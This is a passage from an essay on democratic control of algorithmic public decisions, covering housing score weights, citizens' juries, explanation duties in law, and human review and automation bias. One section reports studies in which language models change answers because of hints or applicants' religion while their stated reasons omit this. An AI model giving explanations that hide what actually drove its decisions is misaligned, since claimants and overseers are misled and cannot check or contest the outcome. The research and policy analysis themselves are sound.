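This is the best argument against treating the human hearing as a sufficient safeguard, but it is less convincing as an argument for doing without one. A model can be well calibrated across a city and still be badly wrong about a woman whose file contains another person's debts, and an audit of averages will not find the error. She would also struggle to enforce a right to calibration, because she would need the records of thousands of other people to show that anything was wrong. The school's appeals were poor and unevenly used, which the school could address by rechecking a random sample of grades as well as those that parents challenge. If an appeal reveals a fault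 in the software, the school can correct every grade that the fault affected, including those of pupils whose parents did not appeal.

Calibration also requires an outcome to compare with the prediction, but no later event shows whether a city was right to give one family a flat before another.

### Ana, Ben and the weight

Suppose a city scores housing applicants from 0 to 100 for waiting time and from 0 to 100 for need, and combines the two:

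*score = w × waiting time + (1 − w) × need*

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and a higher *w* makes waiting time count for more. There is one flat for two applicants, Ana and Ben. Ana scores 80 for waiting time and 50 for need, and Ben scores 40 for waiting time and 80 for need.

| Weight | Ana | Ben | Who gets the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.5 | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 | 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 | Ana |
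| *w* = 0.3 | 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59 | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 80 = 68 | Ben |

They tie when *w* is 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that Ana gets the flat, and below it Ben does.

A conscientious official with all day to review the case can check that Ana has waited as long as the file says and that nobody has overlooked a doctor's letter. These checks can change the result. With *w* at 0.3, a letter that raised Ana's need from 50 to 65 would give her 69.5 points and put her ahead of Ben. But if the facts are right, the official will find no error at either weight, because the software has added up the points correctly both times. Ana and Ben will both have had the individual attention that Article 22 is meant to secure, but the choice of *w* will still have decided which of them loses.

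If the official overruled the ranking because she thinks need should count for more, she would be applying her own weight to Ben's case while the formula's weight applied to everyone else in the city. If she did this consistently, she would be changing housing policy without telling anybody. If she did it only occasionally, applicants' chances would depend on who opened their file. An official should be able to make exceptions for circumstances the formula leaves out, but the formula already sets how much waiting counts compared with need.

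That answer is political, and more data about Ana and Ben would not settle it. People who favour a high *w* can say that a queue is fair because everyone understands it, and that families who have waited have planned their lives around it. Those who favour a low *w* can say that a flat should go where it relieves the most hardship.

The scale for waiting time is another such choice in the formula. Suppose Ana has waited eight years and Ben four. On a scale that reaches 100 points at ten years, they have 80 and 40 points. If a programmer decides that the scale should reach 100 at 20 years, to leave room for longer waits, Ana has 40 points for waiting and Ben has 20. With *w* still at 0.5, the equal weighting the council voted for, Ana's total is now 45 and Ben's is 50, so Ben gets the flat instead of Ana. Councillors who want to control the policy have to approve the scales as well as the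 weight, and it would help to ask for a list of the applicants who would move up or down.

### Society in the loop

A pilot who supervises an autopilot is a human in the loop. Everyone on board wants the plane to land safely, and the pilot needs only to make sure that it does. When a system affects many people with competing interests, nobody can supervise it on behalf of all of them until they have agreed on what it should do. In a paper on this problem, Rahwan summarises the proposal as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL stands for society in the loop and HITL for human in the loop.

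In Rahwan's account, society must agree on how to resolve trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, and on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens. Governments already make such choices. A speed limit of zero would end road accidents but also end driving, so regulators look for a balance the public will accept and adjust it as they learn. The choices inside an algorithm are harder to see. People who are good at identifying moral problems often can't express their expectations in a form engineers can build, and engineers can't always describe a system's behaviour in terms ethicists and lawyers can assess. Someone also has to keep measuring whether the system does what people agreed to, especially if it continues to learn.

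The proposal identifies the right problem but is less clear about how society would reach agreement. One of Rahwan's examples is an online survey about whom a driverless car should protect in an unavoidable accident, which had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. The survey aggregated these decisions, but participants did not have to answer anyone who disagreed with them, and no carmaker or regulator had to act on the result. A city could use such a survey to learn which weight its residents prefer, but the result would not give Ana a reason to accept that weight.

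Ben Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, proposes a procedure for adopting them. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. It could adopt the algorithm only after democratic review and approval of both justifications. This puts the burden on the agency and prevents officials from presenting human sign-off as a safeguard without checking that it works. Experiments can test how well reviewers catch errors. The procedure would also slow down useful systems, so a sensible city would reserve the full version for decisions as serious as housing.

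### How much power to hand over

An authority that says it has involved the public may mean anything from a suggestion box to a binding vote. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish six "Democracy Levels", modeled partly on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. They devised the levels for decisions about AI, mainly by companies and regulators. The last column of the table below applies them to the choice of *w*.

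| Level | What the democratic process does | A housing example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, since the authority decides alone | Officials choose *w* |
| L1 | It informs the authority | A citizens' jury says that need should count for more, and officials decide what that means |
| L2 | It produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The jury sets *w* at 0.3, and the council has 60 days to object |
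| L3 | It makes a binding decision | The jury's *w* applies for two years |
| L4 | Binding processes start automatically under set conditions | A new jury meets whenever the average wait exceeds ten years |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place | Residents' bodies, which check one another, decide when to call a jury and what it may settle |

By this standard, the Bowling Green exercise was at L1, although more than a million votes made its level look higher. An institution can also be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues place the Oversight Board of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, at L4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company, but only at L1 when it advises on general policy. Meta has thus given up more power over single cases than over the rules. Similarly, the law on automated decisions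 protects individuals better than it protects the public's control over policy.

Ovadya and colleagues do not think a higher level is always better. A binding decision by badly informed or unrepresentative people could do real damage, so they also assess the quality of the process, whether the authority can commit to the result, and whether the public knows about and trusts the process. They see a stronger moral case for giving up power when a decision affects third parties, when those people cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. The housing weight meets all three conditions, since few people on the list can easily join another city's.

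The framework fits companies better than elected councils. Nobody elected Meta's executives, so almost any transfer of power from them to a representative group of citizens makes the decision more democratic. A council already has a mandate. If a jury of a few dozen residents could bind it, voters who disliked the new weight would have nobody to vote out, and Lafont would regard this as another shortcut. L2 seems the best level for the housing weight. The council would still make the final decision, but it would have to act openly to depart from the jury's proposal, and the city could require it to publish its reasons, though neither was required in Bowling Green.

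### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester deliberated about choices of this kind for Britain's data protection regulator and a group of health researchers. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. Sabine van der Veer, Lisa Riste and colleagues report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

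The jurors chose between three AI systems, the most accurate of which was the least able to explain its results. They did this for four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution. They favoured accuracy for the two medical tasks but valued explanation at least as highly for the other two. Jurors who wanted explanations said that these could help people do better next time and help staff find and correct bias. Those who preferred accuracy pointed to the effect of mistakes on people's lives and to more efficient services.

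The juries informed guidance on explaining AI decisions that the regulator published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. The guidance advises organisations to consider the setting when deciding what to explain. This effect was real but modest, and clearly at L1. The jurors did not approve or reject any system, and they had no power to return a year later and withdraw permission. Thirty-six people are also too few to show what the country thinks.

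The juries show that people without technical training can make the kind of trade-off that Rahwan says society must make, and can make it differently for different uses. A national rule that always put accuracy first, or always put explanation first, would have gone against their judgement in some of the four settings. A five-day jury cannot replace the years of consultation behind the American formula for allocating kidneys, because it answered a much simpler question. But a jury could consider the case of Ana and Ben in a weekend, with people from the waiting list speaking for both sides.

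### Who should control each stage

Case approval cannot be the main safeguard for a whole housing system. If officials in Cardiff had to consider every household on the list for every home, they would review households more than 13 million times a year. Software has to do most of the sorting, so people have to use the other models to control how it sorts.

| Stage | Main model of control | What software may do |
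|---|---|---|
| Finding out what residents think | Supervision, by an official who reads a sample of the answers and can reject the summary | Translate, group and summarise answers |
| Setting the agenda | Public authorisation, by councillors and by residents who can put forward an item | Suggest related topics, without removing any |
| Writing the rule | Public authorisation, by a council vote on the weight and scales after a jury's proposal | Draft the text and show who would gain or lose |
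| Deciding individual cases | Supervision of the ranking, and case approval for the households at the top | Check eligibility and calculate scores |
| Handling complaints | A human hearing | Sort letters and help applicants write them |

At the stage of individual cases, the supervisor should spend some of her time checking files just below the cut-off, because no commission will ever see them. If she finds that several households in sixth place had missing medical records, she should be able to stop offers until staff have checked the rest. The council that adopted the rule should also give it an end date, such as three years, so that councillors have to look at who got the flats and vote again. If the rule instead stays in force until someone objects, it will usually last a long time, because the people who lose from it are scattered and busy.

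The official who hears complaints needs the power to correct facts and make exceptions, but she should not be able to raise *w* because Ana has persuaded her that waiting deserves more credit. Ana's argument is about the rule, and if the official could only confirm that the sum was right, nobody would have to consider that argument. The official should record the objection and send it to the council, which should have to answer it before it votes on the weight again.

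## Can an algorithm's explanation count as a reason given to citizens?

People who want to challenge a refusal need to know its grounds. Danaher's argument that opaque systems threaten legitimacy was mainly about predictive models, which produced a score without grounds. A language model can refuse a claim and add three clear paragraphs of explanation in whatever language the claimant reads. Supporters of delegation can say that this answers the objection, since claimants would get a fuller explanation from software than they got from an overworked clerk. Critics reply that the explanation is only more output and may have little to do with what produced the refusal.

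### Three letters about one refusal

Suppose a benefit is open to people whose income is below £900 a month. Rosa earns £700, but in March her sister repaid her a £400 loan. A language model reads Rosa's bank statements and refuses her claim. The authority could send her one of three kinds of letter.

| Kind of letter | How it could read | How Rosa could show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal account | "The software counted your sister's £400 as income. Without that payment, it approves your claim." | Have someone run the claim again without the payment |
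| Justification | "The limit is £900. Your income in March was £1,100, so you do not qualify." | Show that a repaid loan is not income under the rules |
| Reason from someone who can be held to it | "I am refusing your claim because I count the £400 as income. If you prove that it repaid a loan, I will reverse my decision. J. Morris, benefits officer" | Send the proof, and appeal if Morris does not keep the promise |

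A causal account describes what produced the output. It can be accurate without defending the decision, and here it reveals a mistake. A justification gives reasons that would support the refusal, whether or not they influenced it. The model might have refused because Rosa's form was full of spelling mistakes, and then cited the income limit because refusal letters usually do. Even if her income were too high, she would have a complaint if people with the same income and better spelling received the money.

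By writing the letter, Morris commits to reversing the decision if the proof arrives and to treating the next claimant with a repaid loan the same way, and has to answer to a manager or tribunal for failing to do so. A model can generate the same words, but if Rosa sent her proof and the model rejected her claim again on a new ground, nobody would have broken a promise. The deliberative argument for giving reasons depends on this kind of commitment, because Rosa's answer matters only if somebody has to respond to it.

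An authority can, however, adopt the model's text as its own. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave, so the agency cannot defend it in court on different ones. Under such a rule, if Rosa disproved the stated ground for refusing her, the refusal would be set aside and the authority would have to decide again. The model's text would then count as a reason because the authority had bound itself to it.

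### What the authority owes Rosa and everyone else

Accountability requires a justification, and in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks who should decide whether it is adequate. Accountability can become a formality if the authority decides, but if each claimant decides, someone who distrusts statistics could veto even an accurate and fair system. Binns proposes public reason as the standard for both the system's factual and moral assumptions. Suppose a rental agency's software has learned from landlords who turned away tenants of a certain religion. Under this standard, the agency could not justify its scores by saying that they match what landlords do, and tenants whom the landlords used to favour could not justifiably object if the agency removed the bias.

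Binns wrote before software could produce public-sounding reasons on demand. A language model can defend refusing Rosa's claim by appealing to fairness between claimants, or defend approving it by appealing to hardship, and both defences might pass the test. The test is therefore more useful when people apply it to the goals and limits the authority set for the system. In discussing opacity, Binns similarly argues that knowing what a system is for may matter more than knowing how it reached one result.

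A related demand is publicity. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authority cannot connect it to the facts and rules in a way that the people affected can follow. On this view, officials must have reasons that link the law to the particular case, and the claimant and the public must have access to them. Christiano gives the underlying argument in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), which is that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can see, because people disagree about justice and tend to misjudge one another's interests.

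Predictive models have trouble meeting both parts of this requirement. A police officer can fine a driver for a measured speed, but not for owning a type of car that speeding drivers often buy. A refusal based on a risk score resembles a fine for owning the car. A letter about Rosa's own income looks much better, but it meets the requirement only if her income determined the result. Defenders of publicity can still accept opaque tools for some steps if the authority publicly justifies introducing them and people decide the appeals. Some philosophers reject the requirement because they think a government can have the right to rule even if ordinary citizens cannot tell that it does. That may be true, but citizens who cannot tell whether their government has that right would not know when to resist.

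Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual's claim to an explanation in *The Right to Explanation*. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, because it authorises their power. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using that power properly and have the right to use it. Citizens therefore need to know which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether small changes in the data would reverse its results, and who authorised the system. They do not need a tailored explanation of every decision or to understand the model's mathematics.

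Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent debt notices to people who had received benefits. The software spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, and claimed benefits for the other six, therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those spent out of work. A letter telling this person "you earned more than you declared" would have sounded like a good justification. Only an account of how the software produced the debt could reveal that it was using a rule it should not have used. Once one person had exposed the rule, everybody with a similar debt had grounds to object, which supports Lazar's view that explanations are a public matter.

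An instrumentalist can answer that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a drug that works over one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in trials, and that patients and doctors usually want the same outcome. But a benefits agency under orders to cut spending does not want the same outcome as Rosa. The citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester made a similar distinction between medicine and other uses.

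### Whether stated reasons match what moved the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. They cannot observe this directly, so they change something in the question and see whether the answer and the stated reasons change together.

In one common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

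In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases, ranging from 40 per cent for the worst model to 90 per cent for the best. DeepSeek-R1 now scored 75 per cent, which Young attributes partly to more explicit hints. A second method of classifying the same cases raised the overall figure to 83 per cent, so these rates depend a good deal on how researchers measure them.

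Models acknowledged the hint in 79 per cent of cases when it was a leaked answer key, but in only 36 per cent when it was a statement that they had previously chosen the same answer. If this carries over to benefits work, an earlier refusal in Rosa's file could influence a model without appearing in the reasons it gives.

Claimants would normally see the final answer but not the working that comes before it. Young found words connected with the hints in about 88 per cent of the working but only 29 per cent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. This does not prove concealment, because the prompt asked the model to select an answer and a short reply may leave things out. But an authority that keeps only the letter sent to the claimant will still have lost much of the evidence.

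Hint tests can also understate how faithful a model's reasoning is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The tests are artificial too, since benefit claims rarely contain hints such as a professor's opinion.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, studied decisions closer to official ones. They had seven models decide on loans, job applications and university admissions, changed one feature of an application at a time, and looked for features that altered decisions without appearing among the stated reasons. In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications,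 it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Three models favoured loan applicants who seemed proficient in English. The unstated effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and the models did mention many other influences. But an applicant given either explanation about the debts would have had no reason to suspect that religion played a part.

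*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of models' explanations. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If an observer predicts correctly 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 85 per cent with them, the explanations have closed a quarter of the gap to perfect prediction. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects such as health and income, explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than a different model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to carry some information about how it decides.

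However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled every observer, all of which were also AI models. An official who gave misleading reasons that often would face many appeals. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that it should not actively intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

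Authorities refuse many applications because something is missing, such as proof of address. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small models choose between short profiles and name a fact that a rejected one lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact. Rastogi then added the supposedly missing facts to other profiles and asked again. In one of three sets of trials, this changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, and in the other two the difference was not statistically significant. Larger models may do better, but an authority should check that a model's claims about missing documents are accurate before sending them to thousands of people.

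### People misreport their reasons too

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often do not know what influenced them. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they often explained why they had preferred the face they had actually rejected.

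Officials are not obviously different from algorithms in this respect. Mandeep Dhami observed bail hearings in two London courts and reported in 2003 that a very simple rule predicted most decisions. The rule used only what the prosecution had asked for and what the police or an earlier court had decided, although the law required magistrates to weigh many other factors.

Supporters of delegation can fairly conclude that nobody should reject a model's explanation merely because it might be a rationalisation, since many human decisions would fail the same test. Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too gloomy, but mainly replies that public explanations don't depend on anyone's private motives. An official can show what procedure she followed, what evidence she had, what rationale she gave and whether she treated similar cases alike. Lazar adds that authorities could provide the same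 information about software.

The comparison is a weaker argument for delegation when it comes to commitment. Morris may be wrong about what first made the claim look doubtful, but still has to honour the letter. Courts also sometimes check whether an official's stated reason was the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court refused to accept the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The reason would have been a lawful one, but the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it and that it had nothing to do with their decision.

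Scale also matters, because a single model's hidden bias against poor spelling would affect every claimant. But an authority can rerun the model on Rosa's file with the spelling corrected, whereas Morris cannot forget the file and judge it afresh. Software can therefore give the authority better evidence of what caused a decision than a clerk's memory does, provided the authority runs such tests and does not simply ask the model to explain the decision.

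### What the law requires

French law comes closest to banning decisions that an authority cannot explain. A 2018 law let public authorities make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. While parliament was considering the bill, its lower house adopted Forteza (2018), *Amendement n° CL237*. The amendment required authorities to control their systems well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the processing had been applied in their case.

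Senators challenged the law, but in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld these provisions because of their safeguards. An authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and describe the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base a decision on the algorithm alone. When someone appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the decision without relying solely on the algorithm. The court also held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

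A language model that does not change after installation might escape that last prohibition, but its user would still have to explain how it processed Rosa's claim. A fluent letter would be intelligible but might not meet that duty. These particular limits apply only to decisions made by algorithm alone, so the safeguards are weaker when an official formally makes the decision.

In a later French case, a students' union objected to a law that kept universities' admissions deliberations, including their algorithms, largely secret. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) discusses the decision, in which the court accepted the secrecy on the condition that every university publish, after each admissions round, the criteria it used and how far it relied on algorithms. That information reaches Lazar's political community even if no applicant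 asks for an explanation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the individual's right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated assessment, although CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that customers must receive an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It need not publish its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be enough, but it could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. CDBF's *The credit scoring company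 must not disclose its algorithm* notes that if the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that interest against the customer's.

In Rosa's case, this judgment favours the letter telling her that her claim would succeed without the £400. A plausible justification would not be enough if the system had reacted to something else. The authority can get the required information by running her claim again without the £400, which is easier and more reliable than interpreting an explanation generated by the model.

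Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions but requires less. If a decision relied on a high-risk AI system and significantly affected someone, that person has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so an authority can't avoid the duty by having an official approve the result. But "main elements" could mean little more than the income limit and Rosa's supposed income, and the article does not require anyone to test whether these affected the model's output. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Claimants may be unable to rely on it before December 2027, because it depends on the category of high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for that category until then.

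### What tests could settle

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", partly because different tests give different results on the same model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model given the same input twice can produce different answers and explanations, so a single run proves little.

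The most promising approach is to test the explanation on the case itself. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI system find odd behaviour in other models, suggest a cause, change the prompt to test it, and collect 30 responses to each version. One model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed two values from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the model made the mistake once in 30. Three tools that read models' internal activity did not help another AI system predict which changes would matter. For now, repeating the decision with altered facts seems to provide better evidence than looking inside the model.

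An investigation cost one or two dollars, so an authority could afford to test a random sample of 1,000 refusals every month. For each one, it would correct the stated defect, run the claim 30 times and record how often the result changed. If a claimant had failed on two grounds, it would have to correct both defects together, since either might be enough for a refusal. It would also need to vary things the letter did not mention, such as spelling, religion and earlier refusals. If the stated grounds reliably predicted the results, and the unmentioned features made no difference, the authority could reasonably treat the letters as accounts of what caused the refusals. It would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

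Good results would not show that the grounds for a decision were acceptable. A model could produce an accurate explanation that it had refused Rosa because people in her street often make false claims, and those grounds would still fail Binns' standard. Good results also would not show who had to reply if Rosa argued that nobody should lose a month's benefit because a relative repaid a loan. A model could record her argument and draft an answer, but somebody with the power to change the rule would have to decide whether she was right.

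## Do human reviewers control the decisions they sign?

Governments usually answer worries about automated decisions by promising that an official will check them. In Rosa's case the official was J. Morris, and the letter had value because Morris had to stand by it. But suppose Morris has 150 such letters to sign in a day and nearly always agrees with the software. Morris is then signing without exercising judgement, and is responsible for the refusal even though nobody has considered whether a repaid loan is income.

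Whether reviewers control the decisions they sign matters to both sides of the argument about delegation. Deliberative democrats want a reviewer whom Rosa could have persuaded with her side of the story. Instrumentalists think reviewers are worth paying only if they improve decisions.

### How a reviewer can make results worse

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 900 of 1,000 benefit claims, and a conscientious reviewer checks them all. She corrects 30 of the 100 errors but also overturns 45 correct results, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 885. A manager who saw that she had changed 75 decisions would rightly conclude that she thinks for herself, but 60 per cent of those changes were mistakes.

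The model produces nine correct results for every error, so her review helps only if the share of errors she overturns is more than nine times the share of correct results she overturns. She overturned 30 per cent of the errors, so her review would have helped only if she had overturned less than 3.3 per cent of the correct results, but she overturned 5 per cent. A more accurate model would make it harder for her review to help. If the model were right in 990 of 1,000 cases, the share of errors she overturned would have to be more than 99 times the share of correct results she overturned.

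More information and time could reverse the result. Suppose the authority can pay for 100 hours of review, which is six minutes for each of 1,000 files. It could instead give the reviewer half an hour for each of the 200 files where the model was least certain, which contain 60 of the errors. She would then have time to telephone claimants and read documents that the model never had.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Correct results overturned | Correct decisions |
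|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Six minutes on every file | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| Half an hour on the 200 least certain files | 45 | 5 | 940 |

The other 40 errors are in files that nobody would open, so the authority should also have her read a random sample of those files. The arrangement depends on the model being more uncertain when it is wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. Its experiment covered one model and one task, and did not test reviewers.

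Incentives could undo these gains. If a reviewer can agree with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's approval to disagree, she will let through some errors she has noticed. If her manager counts only the benefits she wrongly pays, she will check approvals closely and let refusals stand.

Counting correct decisions also gives every mistake equal weight. If the 30 errors she corrected were families wrongly refused a month's income, and the 45 she introduced were small overpayments, many people would prefer her 885 correct decisions to the model's 900. The authority should decide how much worse a wrongful refusal is than an overpayment, which is a political question, before it decides whether review is working.

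### What experiments on reviewers have found

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias weak when people follow a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong when they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. Giving reviewers more time would help with the weak form but might do little for the strong one.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants assessed teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants. This offers some reassurance that people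 don't trust computers blindly, though participants who deferred too much to both sources would have produced the same result.

In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about as common with human advice as with an algorithm's. The civil servants did not show this bias, perhaps because the childcare benefits affair had recently made Dutch officials wary of discrimination.

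Reviewers can also disagree with software often and still fail to stop it from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. Participants followed the advice about 55 per cent of the time in both cases, so they were no more likely to reject it when it came from the discriminatory system. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission team that published an account of the study, the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, partly because of the participants' own biases.

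In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people recruited online chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials. Without advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one racial group, they followed its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13 per cent, so most of it remained.

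Having to do a little extra work also discourages people from correcting software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

Evidence of this kind may exaggerate the problem among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on work that resembled their jobs, and the three studies that did find it under those conditions found much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?*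 (2026) measured automation bias at 9.0 per cent among the American public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Professionals seem to defer less than the public, but the European study shows that they can still fail to stop discrimination.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether review improves accuracy, combining 370 results from 106 experiments. The paper measures differences in standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing experiments with different scales. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

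For review, it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment, the AI classified pictures of birds with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 81 per cent, and together they reached 90. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate at identifying fake hotel reviews, but people managed only 55, and together they reached 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement.

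These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how accurate AI is now. But as models become more accurate than officials at more tasks, human review will lower accuracy in more cases. An instrumentalist could reasonably conclude that reviewers should stop checking the results in those cases. If the law requires a person to decide, however, the relevant comparison is between an official using the software and one working alone, and the official does better with the software.

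Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for laws that rely on them to make oversight effective. Vaccaro and colleagues think giving people and software different parts of a task is more promising, but only three of the experiments tried this.

### A risk score can change the policy

In Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), online participants predicted risks for criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a software-generated score. Nearly every way of presenting the score made their predictions more accurate, but the participants were unable to supervise the software. They could not tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, did not adjust their reliance on the score to match its performance, and showed racial bias in how they responded to it.

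A more accurate prediction does not necessarily lead to a better decision. A judge who thinks a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court must still decide whether that justifies jail. Green and Chen (2020) studied these two steps separately in a later experiment with 2,140 members of the public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. The researchers estimated how risky each participant thought a person was, then examined how that perceived risk affected the participant's decision.

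The scores changed both steps. Participants who decided on government loans for home improvements became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. Those who decided whether to jail defendants before trial reacted more strongly to increases in risk, and the racial disparity in detention rose by 1.9 per cent. These effects offset some of the benefit of better predictions.

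The effects were small, and officials who make such decisions every day may react differently, though Green and Chen point out that judges and financial professionals share many of the same biases. If officials reacted as the participants did, the score would change lending policy without a vote, much as a programmer could change who gets Ana's flat by altering the scale for waiting time. A reviewer checking individual files would find no error in any of them.

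### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how little individual review can achieve when the fault is in the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, traced how the government came to demand money that people did not owe. Welfare staff had long compared benefit records with tax records and investigated differences in about 20,000 cases a year, for example by asking employers when they had paid someone. From 2016, software identified the differences and sent up to 20,000 letters a week. If recipients did not provide payslips or other details, the software calculated a debt from their averaged annual income.

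Staff still answered telephone calls and reassessed debts when recipients objected. In the scheme's first year, before the online system began, staff applied the averages by hand, and the debts were just as unlawful. An official who checked that the figure on the letter matched a year's income divided by 26 would have approved the debt.

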